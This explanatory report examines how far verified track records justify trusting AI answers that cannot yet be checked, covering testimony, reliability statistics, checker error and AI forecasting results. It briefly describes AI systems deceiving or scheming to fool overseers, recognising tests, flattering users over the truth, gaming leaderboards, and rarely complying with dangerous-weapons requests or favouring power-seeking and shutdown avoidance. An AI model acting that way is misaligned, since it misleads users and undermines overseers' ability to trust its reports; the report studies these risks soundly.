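# Trusting unverified AI answers on the strength of verified track records

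## What does it mean to trust an AI answer that nobody can check yet?

Trusting an unverified AI answer means acting on it before anyone can check whether it is right. People often trust human sources this way, as when a patient takes a drug that a doctor prescribes or a pilot takes off on a weather forecast. The usual argument for trusting an AI system is that it has answered many similar questions before, and most of those answers were right when people later checked them. Judging that argument requires both statistics and an older branch of philosophy, which asks when anyone should take another's word.

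Suppose a hospital runs a screening scan through an AI system, and the system marks the scan as clear. No test available that afternoon can show whether there is a tumour too faint to see. The answer was probably right if the patient stays well for two years, and probably wrong if a cancer turns up after eight months, which is why breast screening programmes count such cancers. The hospital has to decide whether to send the patient home before it knows. This report calls whoever makes such a decision the overseer, and calls the system's reading an unverified answer, meaning one that the overseer cannot confirm is correct at the time of using it.

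Unlike the scan, some answers can be checked at once. When a system returns the factors of a large number, the overseer can multiply them together. Other answers may never be checked, such as a claim about what would have happened had a central bank raised rates a year earlier, or much conceptual research. Whether an answer is checkable also depends on when someone needs to use it. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, sorts forecasts by horizon. The next day's news settles some forecasts, so developers can collect results in bulk. Forecasts of one to twelve months yield fewer results, though enough to learn which styles of reasoning do well. According to the essay, developers should expect no results to train on for forecasts beyond a year. A forecast about 2040 can be checked eventually, but not in time for someone who must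 act on it this year.

The question is pressing because AI systems are taking over work that people used to check. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe a shift from AI as a tool to AI as an "epistemic agent", a system that pursues knowledge without continuous human input and changes what other people come to know. They point to AI tutors, peer reviewers and scientists, and to an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of newly published US news articles. They also worry that human review of such systems will become obsolete. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that building useful systems will eventually be easier than getting people to trust the right ones in areas where truth is hard to verify. One alternative to trusting unchecked answers is to make them checkable, by having two systems debate before a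 judge, breaking an argument into steps small enough to spot-check, or demanding a formal proof that a computer can verify.

### Track records, calibration and justified reliance

A later check establishes whether an answer was right. A track record is the full set of a system's checked answers, with the results and an account of how someone chose the cases. People tend to omit that account. If a vendor publishes 500 correct readings, buyers learn very little unless they know whether those were all the readings anybody checked or only the best 500. Ideally the checked cases are a representative sample, meaning they do not differ systematically from the unchecked ones. The standard way to get such a sample is to choose the cases at random.

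When a system gives a probability with its answer, as many do, its calibration also matters. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. (Some philosophers use "calibration" differently, for judging an expert against one's own opinions.) A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing almost nothing. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

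Scoring rules measure this difference. The most common is the Brier score. Huang's *Track Records* uses a version in which higher is better, 1 − (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 30% earns 0.51 if the event happens and 0.91 if it does not. The town's forecaster would average 0.79 over the year, while someone who always said 0% or 100% and was always right would average 1.

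Justified reliance is harder to define. Roughly, an overseer is justified in relying on an answer when the evidence available at the time makes it likely enough to be right, given how much harm a mistake would do. Whether the answer turns out to be right does not determine whether relying on it was justified. Two papers require more than a good score. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) makes rational trust depend on demonstrated reliability, a match between the system's domain and the question, and openness about limitations, and adds that a poor track record gives users good reason to hold back. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) treats accuracy as a precondition and also asks for, among other things, humility about the limits of the system's competence and some way for users to evaluate its output.

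Part of the reason is that an answer can be wrong in two ways. The system may have been unable to give the right answer, because the tumour was too faint or the training data held too few scans like this one. Or it could have produced a better answer, but its training steered the output towards something other than the truth, such as whatever pleases the user. A person who erred in the first way would be making an honest mistake, while the second could amount to lying.

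In *Experts*, a paper on how lay people should judge specialists, Goldman (2001) describes a case in between, where an interest biases someone's sincere opinions. Goldman's example is a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies that non-profit organisations funded and 5% of those that drug companies funded, a gap that could arise without anyone lying.

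Errors that come from ignorance usually show up in a track record. A system that cannot detect faint tumours will keep missing them, and later checks will find the misses at a fairly steady rate. But a system whose output follows something other than the truth can score well for as long as the two coincide. Forethought proposes testing for this by having a team make an AI adviser as subtly misleading as possible and seeing whether people notice. If the adviser can fool them about the next twelve months, they should assume that a scheming system, one that hides its own aims, could also fool them about longer horizons, and probably about short-range forecasts in rare, high-stakes situations that the system can recognise.

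### The novice and the expert

Most users do not go through any of this before accepting an answer. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues that in ordinary conversation people treat an AI system as an informant by default, and have to make a deliberate effort to treat its output as raw data. The evidence is partly introspective, though anyone can observe people arguing with chatbots and citing them.

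Philosophers call taking someone's word "testimony", and most accounts of it require a speaker who intends to communicate, a mental state that current AI systems probably lack. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, reviews two attempts to avoid this requirement. Ori Freiman coins "AI-testimony" for outputs that convey a proposition, that no human directly helped to produce, and that strike the reader much as human testimony would. Rico Hauswald widens the idea of an epistemic authority to cover anything that indicates the truth strongly enough. Bell objects that Hauswald's definition would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age, and that neither redefinition helps anyone choose between two systems that disagree.

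Bell prefers to reason about an AI system as if it were a human testifier whenever the differences between the two do not affect the question at hand, and thinks they do not affect the choice between two rival systems. That seems too quick, because the differences Bell lists include further training and the possibility of hacking, and either can change a system after it has earned its record. Still, treating AI systems this way makes it possible to draw on the much larger literature on human experts.

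The problem in that literature goes back to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Goldman restates it for a novice who hears two experts disagree and has no opinions in their field worth relying on. The novice might weigh the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and appraisals, signs of bias, or past track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these.

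Agreement is weaker than it looks, for a reason that bears on anyone who puts the same question to several AI systems. Let H be a hypothesis that X believes, and suppose that Y believes it too. By Bayes' rule, learning both facts multiplies the odds on H by

[P(X believes H | H true) ÷ P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X does, H false)].

If Y is as likely to agree with X when H is false as when it is true, the second bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence for H. This holds whether Y agrees with X 80% of the time or 40%. Two AI systems trained on much the same text could easily come close to meeting this condition.

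Novices have trouble judging experts by their track records, because scoring past answers requires knowing the right ones. Goldman's solution is that the same claim can be "esoteric", open only to experts, at one time and place and "exoteric", open to anyone, at another. In 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day can look up and check. If someone keeps making claims of this kind and keeps turning out to be right, novices can infer, without learning any astronomy, that the person has a way of knowing that novices lack. Similarly, when a mechanic names a fault and applies the remedy, the car's owner can see that it starts.

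A good track record could be due to luck. Goldman answers that many expert questions have a vast number of possible answers, so a doctor who picks the one medicine that works out of tens of thousands has probably not guessed. The same reasoning makes luck a more plausible explanation for the scan, where the only answers are "clear" and "not clear". Most people who attend screening are also healthy, so a system that marked every scan as clear would be right nearly all the time, and its record would be no evidence of skill.

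Goldman does not claim to have solved the whole problem. A juror cannot leave the courtroom to find out how two expert witnesses did in earlier cases, and most novices are in a similar position. The argument also relies only on claims whose truth eventually becomes plain. Goldman treats success on those claims as a sign of expertise in the field, but does not ask whether that expertise extends to questions in the field that nobody will ever be able to settle.

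Relying on track records can cause problems even when everyone has access to them. Huang built a computer model in which every track record is complete, correct and public. Simulated scientists try to estimate how biased a coin is, choosing among six hypotheses. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and scores everyone's predictions. In one version, the scientists form their beliefs only from their own tosses, while in the other they also blend in the average opinion of the colleagues with the best records, from the top 5% to the top half depending on the scientist. Blending made the community less accurate overall, and the scientists whom others consulted most were less reliably the accurate ones, because the group converged too early on the opinions of a few. AI systems that learn from one another's output look more like the second version, while an overseer who reads the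 records without influencing the answers is closer to the first.

### Reliable methods that nobody can inspect

Goldman's novice judges people, but a parallel debate, which started with computer simulation, is about methods. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the elements that matter to its justification. Any large computation is opaque to everyone in this sense, because it has too many steps, run too fast, for a person to follow. If believing a result required checking every step, nobody would have grounds to believe a climate model.

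Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, reply with a view they call computational reliabilism. It adapts Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman gives the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's cup is more likely to be good than if a bad machine had made today's by luck. Similarly, if a simulation reliably produces trustworthy results, researchers can have grounds for believing its next result without following the computation.

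In Goldman's original theory, the process only has to be reliable, and the believer needs no reason to think it is. Durán and Formanek also require anyone who calls a method reliable to be able to say why. They accept four sources of support: tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and matches measurements, agreement between differently built models, the method's track record of successes and failures, and expert judgement. They warn that a method with a good track record in one field may fail in a completely different one, and they don't say how much each source should count.

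In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the view to machine learning and uses a notorious case to show why a high score alone is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a neural network to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal", using more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them showing people without criminal convictions. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that overfitting did not explain the original result.

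Durán still counts the network as unreliable. It performed well technically, but it wasn't based on any concept or theory of criminality, and Durán also wants sound scientific practice and scrutiny by a wider community. That verdict is convincing for this network, since a score on one collection of photographs is little evidence of how it would perform on other people's faces. A system with a long record on real and representative cases but no theory behind it would be a harder case, because trust in it would have to rest mostly on the record.

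Humphreys objects to all such views because reliabilists count successes, and some errors are too serious to count as just one more failure. Durán (2025) calls this a compelling challenge in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*. The Ariane 5 rocket, for example, reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. About 37 seconds after launch, the software tried to store a velocity reading in a format too small to hold it, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. By frequency alone, this was one failure after a run of successes, but nobody would have gone on trusting the software.

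Durán replies that a grave error need not end trust permanently, and gives rules for deciding how to respond. The first is to run the system again under similar conditions. If the same error recurs, it is almost certainly systematic; otherwise, it may have been bad luck. If conditions have changed, as when a face recogniser built for bare faces is used on people in surgical masks, Durán recommends suspending reliance there until the old conditions return or someone adapts the system. Durán also recommends adopting better grounds for judging reliability if they emerge, and leaving anything developers overlooked altogether to wider scrutiny. NarxCare, a prescription-monitoring system, flagged a patient as a drug abuser because the record listed her pets' medicines under her name, a mistake that checking her medical history would have exposed.

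Durán concedes that these rules probably do not cover every case, and that a rerun is not always possible, as with the Ariane launch. When answers are unverified, an overseer can watch for changed conditions in advance, but can apply the other rules only after somebody has noticed an error. A missed tumour may take eight months or two years to surface, and the system goes on reading scans in the meantime. Durán's rules are useful for repairing trust after a failure. How much trust to extend beforehand depends on how rare an error could be and still show up in a record of a given length, which the rules leave open.

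## How much do checked answers prove about the next unchecked one?

A run of correct answers rules out frequent errors much more easily than rare ones. The difference is easiest to see in the most favourable case, where the checked answers are a representative sample and the system never changes. Overseers seldom work under these conditions, because easy cases get checked more often than hard ones, developers replace their systems, and some systems can recognise a test. But a record that is too short to prove something in the favourable case is also too short in practice.

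### Counting clean checks

Suppose a system gets a fraction p of cases wrong, and someone checks n cases at random. The chance that all n answers are right is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run would be a remarkable coincidence. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which the coincidence would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate after n checks without an error, and statisticians call it the rule of three. So 300 clean checks bound the error rate at 1%, and bounding it at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean checks.

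For 99% confidence, the 3 in the 3/n bound becomes 4.6, so the overseer needs about 460 clean checks to reach the same 1%. A single error raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% after 300 checks. Getting back to 1% takes about 470 checks in all, if there are no more errors.

It also matters which cases are counted in n. A hospital that uses an AI system to read screening scans mostly worries about missed tumours, so the relevant cases are the people who had cancer. Suppose that is six in every thousand people screened. A record of 300 correct readings would then include about two cancers. To show that the system misses fewer than 1% of cancers, the hospital needs 300 cancers with no misses, which means following up about 50,000 scans.

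The "95%" means that if the true error rate were above 1%, fewer than one in twenty batches of 300 checks would contain no errors. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this system's error rate is below 1%. To calculate that chance, or the chance that the next answer is right, the overseer needs what statisticians call a prior, a view of how good the system was likely to be before anyone checked it.

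### What the overseer believed beforehand

The best-known formula for the next case is Laplace's rule of succession, from the 18th century. If s of n answers were right, the chance that the next one is right is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After 300 right answers out of 300, the rule gives 301/302, or 99.7%. It follows from assuming that every error rate between 0% and 100% was equally likely at the start. In effect, it adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one to the record.

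The imaginary wrong answer hardly matters if the record already contains thirty real ones. If the record contains none, it is the only error in the calculation and determines the result. Here is the chance that the next answer is wrong under three different priors:

| Prior | After 30 errors in 300 checks | After no errors in 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Every error rate is equally likely | 10.3% | 1 in 302 |
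| Rates near 0% and 100% are more likely (the "Jeffreys prior") | 10.1% | 1 in 602 |
| 50% chance that the system never errs; otherwise every rate is equally likely | 10.3% | about 1 in 91,000 |

The three overseers' estimates nearly agree when the checks find thirty errors, but if they find none, the first and last estimates differ by a factor of about 300, and the gap widens as the error-free run gets longer. A run of 300 error-free checks does not establish an error rate of 1 in 91,000, because nearly all of the confidence in that figure comes from allowing beforehand for the possibility that the system is perfect.

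Engineers who assess safety-critical software can use conservative Bayesian inference when they cannot defend a complete prior. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that a prior should capture all of someone's initial beliefs and nothing else, which is difficult for an unknown error rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only some of those beliefs. An assessor might say, "I am 50% confident that the error rate is at most 1 in 1,000." The method considers every prior that fits this statement, updates each on the test results, and reports the least favourable result. In the notation of *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), confidence in a bound b after n clean tests is the lowest value of P(error rate ≤ b | n clean tests) that any allowed prior gives.

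In this example the worst prior is easy to find. It puts 50% on an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the worst rate that still fits the assessor's statement. The other 50% goes just above the claimed bound, where a bad system has the best chance of passing the tests. For a claimed bound of 1% and 300 clean checks, confidence in the bound is

(0.5 × 0.999^300) / (0.5 × 0.999^300 + 0.5 × 0.99^300) ≈ 94%

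An assessor who started 10% confident would end at 63%, and one who started at 90% would end above 99%. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) reports that the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as assessors specify more of the prior.

The method can be very strict. These assessors had expressed no opinion about error rates below 1 in 10,000, so none of them could claim a rate that low, however many clean checks they collected. That strictness seems about right for the unverified answers of a new kind of system. Few people have good grounds for believing in advance that an AI system errs less than once in 10,000 answers, and anyone who has them should be able to state them.

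### Long jobs and extreme reliability

A 1% error rate matters more in long jobs where each step depends on earlier ones, and AI agents increasingly do such jobs. If each step goes wrong with probability p, the chance of at least one error in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 100 steps at 1% each, that is 63%, so only about one job in three finishes without a mistake. To complete 99% of these jobs without error, the system needs an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step, and showing that it meets this rate takes about 30,000 checked steps with no errors. Checking 300 complete jobs instead would involve the same number of steps.

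This calculation assumes that errors are independent and are never corrected. If errors cluster in a few hard jobs, more of the other jobs will be free of errors. An agent that notices and fixes its own mistakes will also do better than the formula predicts.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, apply the same formula to a much harder version of the problem. They consider flight-control programs, which typically process ten or more inputs a second. They assume that the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy of the system would expect to wait 1.14 million years for it to fail. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years,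 but a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate.

Fixing bugs along the way does not help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed one bug and on fewer than 0.1% after they removed six. Extending that trend, they calculate that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

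Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system gets one input a month in real use and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the same standard in 16 days. Many AI systems seem to qualify, since they can answer a month's questions in minutes, but Butler and Finelli add that testers must also find out whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. With unverified answers, this checking is the main constraint. An AI system could read a million scans in a few days, and the hospital would still wait two years to learn which of the patients stayed well.

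Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, come to the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer had no strong opinion about it beforehand. They show that the chance of it running for another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half. So a program that has worked for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of working for another 1,000, and it would have to work for a billion hours without failure before we could give it an even chance of working for a billion more.

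An observer with a more favourable prior can claim more. Littlewood and Strigini look for priors that would let someone who sees 1,000 hours without a failure conclude that the program has a 50% chance of lasting a million. One such prior already gave it a 46% chance before the test began, so the test raised the chance by four percentage points.

Littlewood and Strigini also consider other kinds of evidence, such as a developer's past successes, formal proofs, and several separately written programs that vote on each output. All of these help, but not nearly enough to close the gap. Separately written programs tend to fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them, and the same could easily happen to several AI systems voting on a difficult scan. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing systems so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. They cite British nuclear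 industry guidelines under which safety assessments could never assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, which is roughly the failure rate that 30,000 tests without a failure can support.

Later standards have not solved the problem. The 2010 edition of the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level. But according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also acknowledges that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

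Self-driving cars raise the same difficulty at a less extreme level. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation start from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that average. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years. By then the developers would have changed the software many times, and strictly speaking the count should restart with every change.

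### What a few random checks can buy

Small samples are much more useful when errors are common, or when the overseer only has to decide which of several systems is best.

Suppose a historian wants to know what share of the letters in a large archive mention illness. An AI system reads 10,000 of them and marks 60% as mentioning it, but it misreads some. The historian draws another 400 at random, runs the system on them, and then reads them personally. The system marks 244 of the 400 (61%), but the historian finds that only 224 (56%) mention illness. The system's figure for the checked letters is five points too high, so the obvious correction is to subtract five points from its 60% for the first 10,000, giving 55%.

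Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For an average, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ f(Xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [Yⱼ − f(Xⱼ)]

where f(X) is the AI system's answer on case X and Y is the true answer. The first sum runs over the N unchecked cases and the second over the n checked ones. The second term corrects the system's average bias, whatever its cause, so nobody needs to know how the system works or why it errs.

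The correction also saves labour. Suppose the historian's 400 letters included 28 that the system had wrongly marked and 8 that it had missed. The combined estimate then has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, compared with almost 5 points for the 400 letters alone. Without the AI system, the historian would have to read about 1,000 letters to get the smaller margin. Using the AI system alone would give a margin of 1 point, but the estimate would be 5 points too high.

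If the AI system's answers are poor enough, using them can make the estimate less precise than one based on the checked cases alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying the AI system's answers by a weight λ chosen from the data. Setting λ to 1 gives the original formula, and at 0 the estimate uses only the checked cases. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the AI system is biased.

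Researchers now often use this method to evaluate AI systems. One model grades thousands of answers, and people regrade a small sample. Most versions require the sample to be random, or at least chosen without regard to earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) relaxes this requirement for rankings in which earlier results influence which models people compare next.

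The method corrects the average but leaves an overseer as unsure about each individual answer as before. The historian still doesn't know which of the unread letters the system misread. The method also can't detect rare errors. If the historian had found no misreadings among the 400 letters, the correction would have been zero, but the rule of three would still allow an error rate of up to 0.75%.

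Choosing between AI systems takes surprisingly few checks. Imagine an overseer who consults N advisers over n rounds, follows one of them each time, and can afford to learn the right answer in only about m rounds. *Prediction Learning and Games*, a textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, describes a simple strategy:

1. Give each adviser the same weight, and in each round follow an adviser picked at random in proportion to the weights.
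2. Toss a biased coin that comes up heads with probability m/n, and check the answer only on heads.
3. After a check, reduce the weight of every adviser who was wrong. The size of the reduction is in proportion to n/m, so that each checked error also stands in for those that went unchecked.

On average, the overseer makes at most

n × √(2 ln N / m)

more errors than the best single adviser would have made. With 10 advisers, 10,000 rounds and 1,000 checks, that is about 680 extra errors, or 7 in every 100 rounds. Checking every round would reduce the bound to about 215, so doing a tenth of the checking makes the guarantee roughly three times worse. The number of extra errors per round depends only on m and N, which means that 1,000 random checks would do as well over a million rounds.

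Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005) showed in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* that no strategy can do substantially better in the worst case. They also showed that the average excess can shrink to zero even when the number of checks grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one an opponent picks to cause trouble, because nobody can predict the coin. It would fail if an adviser could tell which rounds the overseer would check. The guarantee is also only relative to the best adviser. If the best of the ten is wrong 30% of the time, the overseer will end up wrong about 30% of the time.

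Later work improves on these numbers in special cases. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, Castro, Hellström and van Erven choose which rounds to check as they go, which can save many checks. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024) let the overseer check before acting, as when a social network sends some posts to a human moderator before deciding whether to flag them. Ignoring constant factors, 100,000 such checks in a million rounds reduce the bound on extra errors from about 3,200 to about 100. That is a strong reason to check in advance where possible, but some answers can't be checked until later events settle them.

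### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

The rule of three treats each check as a pass or fail. A tester can learn more from each case by seeing how close the system came to failing.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to predict failures that a small test is unlikely to catch. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so it might refuse a request for dangerous instructions 999 times and comply once. An ordinary test would probably record a pass, but the query still has a 0.1% chance of producing the dangerous answer, which they call its elicitation probability. They estimate this probability for every query in a test set, either by sampling many answers or by reading the probability of a particular output directly from the model.

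Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. If each query with elicitation probability p gets the score −log(−log p), extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores should rise in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the number of queries they expect in real use.

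They tested this on several Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Forecasts for the most dangerous query were that close 72% of the time across all test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The approach also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the average error in the worst-case probability was 0.05.

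A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is an improvement on testing 900 queries without a failure, from which we could conclude only, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1 query in 300 causes a failure. To get this improvement, Jones and colleagues assume that the queries in real use come from the same source as those in the test, that ten scores are enough to determine the line, and that the line stays straight beyond the data. They checked the last assumption only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, while popular systems handle billions of queries a day.

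A more basic obstacle for unverified answers is that the method requires a way to recognise failures. Jones and colleagues could do this automatically, for example by looking for the word "bleach" in instructions for making chlorine gas. When nobody can tell a wrong answer from a right one, nobody can measure how often a query produces wrong answers. The method therefore suits rare but obvious failures, such as dangerous instructions, much better than subtle ones, such as missing a faint tumour in a scan.

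### Mistakes by the checker

So far, every check has given the right verdict. Real checkers make mistakes, especially when the checker is another AI model. Let e be the system's true error rate, c the share of wrong answers that the checker catches, and f the share of right answers that it wrongly rejects. The error rate that the checks report will then be, on average,

r = c × e + f × (1 − e)

Suppose the true error rate is 1%, and a checker catches 80% of wrong answers and rejects 2% of right ones. The reported error rate will be about 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate, and most of the reported errors will be false alarms. If the true rate is 30%, the same checker will report about 25%, which is too low.

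If c and f are known, the overseer can solve for the true error rate: e = (r − f) / (c − f). This works worst when errors are rare. Suppose the overseer estimated the 2% false-alarm rate by trying the checker on 200 answers known to be right. That estimate could easily be off by a percentage point, and the corrected error rate would be off by even more, making it useless if the true rate is 1%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared this correction with prediction-powered inference, which needs no separate estimates of c and f. Prediction-powered inference gave less biased estimates and narrower margins of error. Both methods still require someone to establish the truth for a random subset of answers.

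Missed errors are more dangerous than false alarms because they make the system look better than it is. If a checker never raises a false alarm but catches only half of the wrong answers, a run of 300 clean checks bounds the true error rate at 2% instead of 1%. If the checker never catches a certain kind of error, a clean run of any length is no evidence that the system avoids it. This can happen when the checker is a model that learned from the same data as the system it grades. Waiting for the outcome doesn't help either if the outcome goes unrecorded. When a patient moves away and a different hospital finds the cancer, the first hospital may go on counting the scan as a correct reading.

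## What have later checks of AI answers shown?

Four kinds of work now have enough carefully recorded results to judge AI systems by: forecasting, predicting the shapes of proteins, breast screening, and technical work such as calculations, proofs and code. AI systems have done well in all four, often as well as experts. How strong the evidence is in each case depends on who picked the cases and how well the answers were checked.

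### Forecasting

Forecasting is the clearest case, because the forecaster commits to a probability before anyone knows the answer, and the event then either happens or doesn't. For yes-or-no questions, forecasters usually define the Brier score as (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. (Huang's version subtracts this from 1.) Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

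*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a good score does not prove good calibration. Suppose a system always puts 95% on one side of a question and is right 85% of the time. Its average score is about 0.14, which beats the 0.21 of a well-calibrated system that always says 70%. But anyone who relies on its 95% faces a 15% risk of error while believing the risk is 5%.

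The best-known test of AI forecasters is ForecastBench, which compares them with "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its questions come from data series such as share prices, and from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. Systems must wait 50 days after submitting their forecasts to appear on the main leaderboard.

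The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions over the same months. The organisers hide the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals beat a team of the best bots by 20 points per question on the platform's scale, where 0 is a draw. In spring 2026 they won by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval running from a bot win by 2.4 points to a professional win by 4.9. The newest results, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), put the professionals ahead by 0.26 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually in the summer, compared with nine of ten in the spring.

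So the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people, at least on questions that resolve within a few months. One of the two main objections to the ForecastBench result is that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. They and the latest models have answered none of the same questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard each set of questions was, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* explains. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raises this objection. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

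The other objection is that systems may be copying the market price, which forecasters receive on market questions and which is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) went through the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August 2026 and found that 442 had scored worse than they would have by repeating the price they were given. None had clearly beaten the price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. This matters to an overseer whose question has no market, because part of a system's record may reflect the market's skill. Copying can't explain all the results, though. Data-series questions come with no market price, and by July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard of only those questions. The bots in the Metaculus contest couldn't see the professionals' forecasts either.

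Scores from different tests are hard to compare. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models without web search on 3,000 resolved market questions. On questions that resolved after their training data ended, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Those scores are much worse than 0.101, but the questions were different, and always giving the average frequency of "yes" would have scored only about 0.216. Upgrading to a newer or larger Claude model made no significant difference, while scores varied more between subjects than between those models. An overseer deciding how far to trust an election forecast should probably look at the system's record on elections before its overall score.

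The record is weaker in some areas. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. AI progress has also been hard to predict. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI agents solved one in September. That miss alone is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, which is harder to explain as bad luck.

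Errors that all go in one direction also reduce the number of independent checks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system could top a leaderboard of questions about American politics. The system could pick one winner for the next presidential election and answer every other question as if that candidate had won. Half the time it would do very well on hundreds of questions after making only one lucky guess. The formulas for counting clean checks would count this as hundreds of successes.

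### Tests on past events

Waiting for events is slow, so developers often test a new model on questions whose answers are already known, telling it to forecast as if the date were, say, January 2024. This method, called backtesting, gives results in an afternoon, but the answers can leak to the model in several ways.

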